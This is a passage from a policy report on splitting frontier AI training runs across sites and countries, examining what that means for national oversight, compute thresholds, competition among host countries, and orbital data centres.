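That is about a thousandth of MAREA's capacity, so an ocean would no longer be much of an obstacle. Whether the resulting model would be as good is still an open question. In tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters, this method matched ordinary training. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites earlier work on DiLoCo in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computation. Nobody has published a test on a model of frontier size.

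### The largest demonstrations

| Developer | Model | Sites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2025 | 340 billion parameters | Two, 1,000 km apart, with 3,072 chips in all | 96% of the speed of a single site |
| Google, 2026 | 12 billion parameters | Four US regions, linked at 2–5 gigabits a second | More than 20 times faster than conventional methods |
| Prime Intellect, 2024 | 10 billion parameters | Volunteers' machines on three continents | 6 × 10^22 FLOP completed over the internet |

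Nvidia used ordinary step-by-step exchange between Chicago and northern Virginia. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports the Google run. Only Prime Intellect's run crossed national borders, and it used less than a thousandth of the computation that triggers California's law.

Developers have divided much larger runs without publishing the details. Google has said it trained its first Gemini model across several sites, and OpenAI has said it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to the technical notes *multicluster training*. Microsoft says the network between its AI data centres can carry 400 terabits a second. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that equipment makers expect developers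 to split more runs across sites, because power and cooling now limit how many chips fit in one place.

Most of this construction is within one country. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single campuses for as long as they can get enough power, because each extra site adds points of failure, engineering work and another set of regulators. Meta has built this way in Ohio, where it connected hundreds of thousands of chips in neighbouring buildings into one machine and plans to reach about a million. Using sites in two American states already brings these difficulties, so a developer is unlikely to spread a run over several countries just to avoid a notice requirement.

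Volunteer networks could also avoid oversight, since they could train a model without any large site. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that their biggest runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier models. Those runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in five or six years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that the networks could gather enough chips to do so this decade. Even without catching up, they could produce models that rules based on large data centres would not cover.

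### What splitting does to a government's authority

When a developer splits a training run between countries, each government has part of the run in its territory, but what each can do depends on how the developer divides the work.

| How the developer divides the run | What each site holds | If one host stops its site |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies, updated together | The whole model | Every site waits until engineers drop the missing one |
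| Full copies, loosely linked | The whole model, slightly different at each site | The others carry on |
| Layers of the model shared out | Part of the model | The run stops until another site takes over those layers |
| One site updates the weights, others generate practice answers | The whole model, a few steps old | The run slows down |

With the first two methods, more governments could examine the model, since each could ask for a test of the copy on its soil, but each would have less power to stop the run. In Epoch AI's 23-site example, losing an average site would lengthen the 100-day run by less than five days. Google's loosely linked method makes leaving a country even easier, because sites can join and drop out while training continues. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated adding extra machines for parts of a run, and the finished model was no worse.

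If a developer splits a model's layers between data centres in different countries, each host country can stop the run, but none has a complete model to test. Developers have used this method over the internet only for small models, though Nvidia considers it suitable for links between data centres.

The last method could mislead inspectors. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computing power. In one run by Prime Intellect, the machines generating answers used four times as much computation as those doing the training. Power readings from a site that only generated answers would probably look like ordinary inference, and the host might never learn that its chips were helping to train a model.

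Splitting a run across countries can also keep it below national thresholds. If a developer divided a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among four countries, each would host 5 × 10^25, and none would reach a national threshold of 10^26 that counted only local computation. To catch such a run, rules need to count all the computation used for the model, as those in the EU and California do, and hosts need to compare their records. American export rules already count linked sites together, but only to limit what Chinese companies can rent.

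Without such cooperation, each host government would have some information about the run but could do little to oversee it. The developer's home state would be better placed than any of the hosts, because the engineers who coordinate the sites work for a single company subject to that state's law.

### Competition among hosts

Even if a run can't move once it has started, the developer can choose where to start it. Many people who study regulation fear that countries will give up oversight to attract developers. Shipping is the standard example, because a ship's owner can register it in a country with low taxes and light rules. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 per cent of the world's tonnage, though their citizens own little of it.

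Governments that host AI data centres have shown some of the same behaviour. Saudi Arabia's draft law would let foreign law govern data centres on its soil, and Mississippi let xAI run turbines without permits that critics say it needed. The Emirates' modelled lead over the United States before the war with Iran was 3.5 per cent, small enough that a costly condition could offset it.

A counterargument is that companies and governments prefer hosts they can trust. The Emirates gained licence-free access to American hardware after G42 had offered to let Washington monitor its chips. This suggests that a host can gain by accepting supervision, at least of who uses the chips, although the Emirates' military support also contributed to the decision.

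Shipping also offers some support for this view. In 1982 fourteen European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones. The group later began ranking countries by how the ships under their flags performed, and ships from well-ranked countries now face fewer inspections. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have long ranked well, so competition for shipowners hasn't prevented them from enforcing standards when poor standards would delay their customers' ships.

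Europe's small share of AI computing is weak evidence that strict rules drive developers away. The AI Act applies to models sold in Europe wherever they are trained, so a developer selling there can't avoid it by building elsewhere. Slow construction explains more of Europe's small share than strict rules do. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for very large AI sites, and a year later nobody had started building one.

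No host has yet imposed a safety condition on training, so there is no direct evidence of how developers would respond. The financial model gives a rough idea. A 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month at first, so a three-day pause would cost about $20 million. Opening three months sooner would gain the developer $178 million, enough to cover eight such pauses. A host where sites take longer to open cannot offer that gain and might feel pressure to impose no conditions.

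### When agreement among a few hosts would be enough

Host countries could avoid undercutting each other by agreeing on the same conditions. Only countries with sites where a developer could otherwise move its run would need to join.

An agreement to oversee runs that need a whole leading site would have to include very few countries. In late 2026, a rule in the United States alone would have covered the three largest sites. A developer trying to avoid that rule would have needed about two years to build a comparable site abroad, and the US government could have refused to license the chips for it. A month-long run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 100 MW, so an agreement covering runs of that size would have to include many more countries.

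An agreement among the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia would do much less to restrain an American developer, which could train in the United States instead. It could still stop the three countries from competing for developers by loosening oversight. It would also be a stronger restraint on a company that can't easily use American sites.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a wider partnership in which democracies would give each other's AI projects fast approval and adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting. Its main aim is to keep most AI computing in democratic countries, but combining fast approval with common standards would also be a good way to apply safety conditions. Members could offer fast approval only to developers that accepted the common standards, which would make joining more attractive than staying out.

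Any such group would lose coverage over time. If the largest sites keep growing at the current rate, a cluster the size of New Carlisle's will be ordinary within a few years, and countries outside the group may have one. Better training methods also reduce the computation needed to train a model with a given ability. A small group of hosts could control the most capable new models for a while, but it would have to admit new members as the same abilities became easier to reproduce.

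### Data centres in orbit

Some companies hope to avoid the shortage of power and land by putting data centres in space, where solar panels can work almost continuously. Although no country owns orbit, a training run there would still be subject to national law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction and control over it. The treaty also requires governments to authorise and continually supervise their companies' activities in space.

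A company putting a data centre in orbit would have less choice of registry than a shipowner does. Only a launching state can register a spacecraft, meaning a country that launches it, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility. If SpaceX launched its own data centre from Texas, the United States would almost certainly be both the state of registry and the company's home state. There would be no host state whose officials could enter the building, as there is for a data centre on the ground. Inspectors could count the chips before launch but not afterwards, although the ground stations that receive the data would still be in some country's territory.

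Little computing hardware has been launched into orbit so far. In May 2025 China launched twelve satellites for a planned computing constellation. That November the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 and used it to train a very small language model. At the usual 40 per cent utilisation, that chip would need about 8,000 years to complete 10^26 FLOP.

The plans are much larger. Google has said it will launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 to test its own AI chips. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. The following month it gave a target of 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne. At that rate, 100 MW of computing would weigh 1,000 tonnes, more than twice as much as the International Space Station, and would take ten launches of 100 tonnes each.

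Putting 100 MW of computing in orbit is conceivable if SpaceX's largest rocket flies often and cheaply, but launch is only part of the problem. The satellites would need about 300,000 square metres of solar panels, or some 40 football pitches, if the panels convert 25 per cent of sunlight. They would also need very large radiators, since there is no air or water to carry away the heat. Above all, the chips would have to exchange results between moving satellites nearly as fast as they do inside a building, or use a training method that needs less communication, which nobody has shown to work at frontier scale.

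Orbital data centres are therefore unlikely to host frontier training this decade. Answering users' queries is a more plausible early use, because one satellite can do it without the others. Google expects launch costs to fall far enough for orbital data centres to compete with those on the ground only in the mid-2030s, while Elon Musk has predicted that this will take two or three years. Even if Musk is right about the cost, an orbital cluster would have to compete on size with sites such as Microsoft's in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 MW in 2028.
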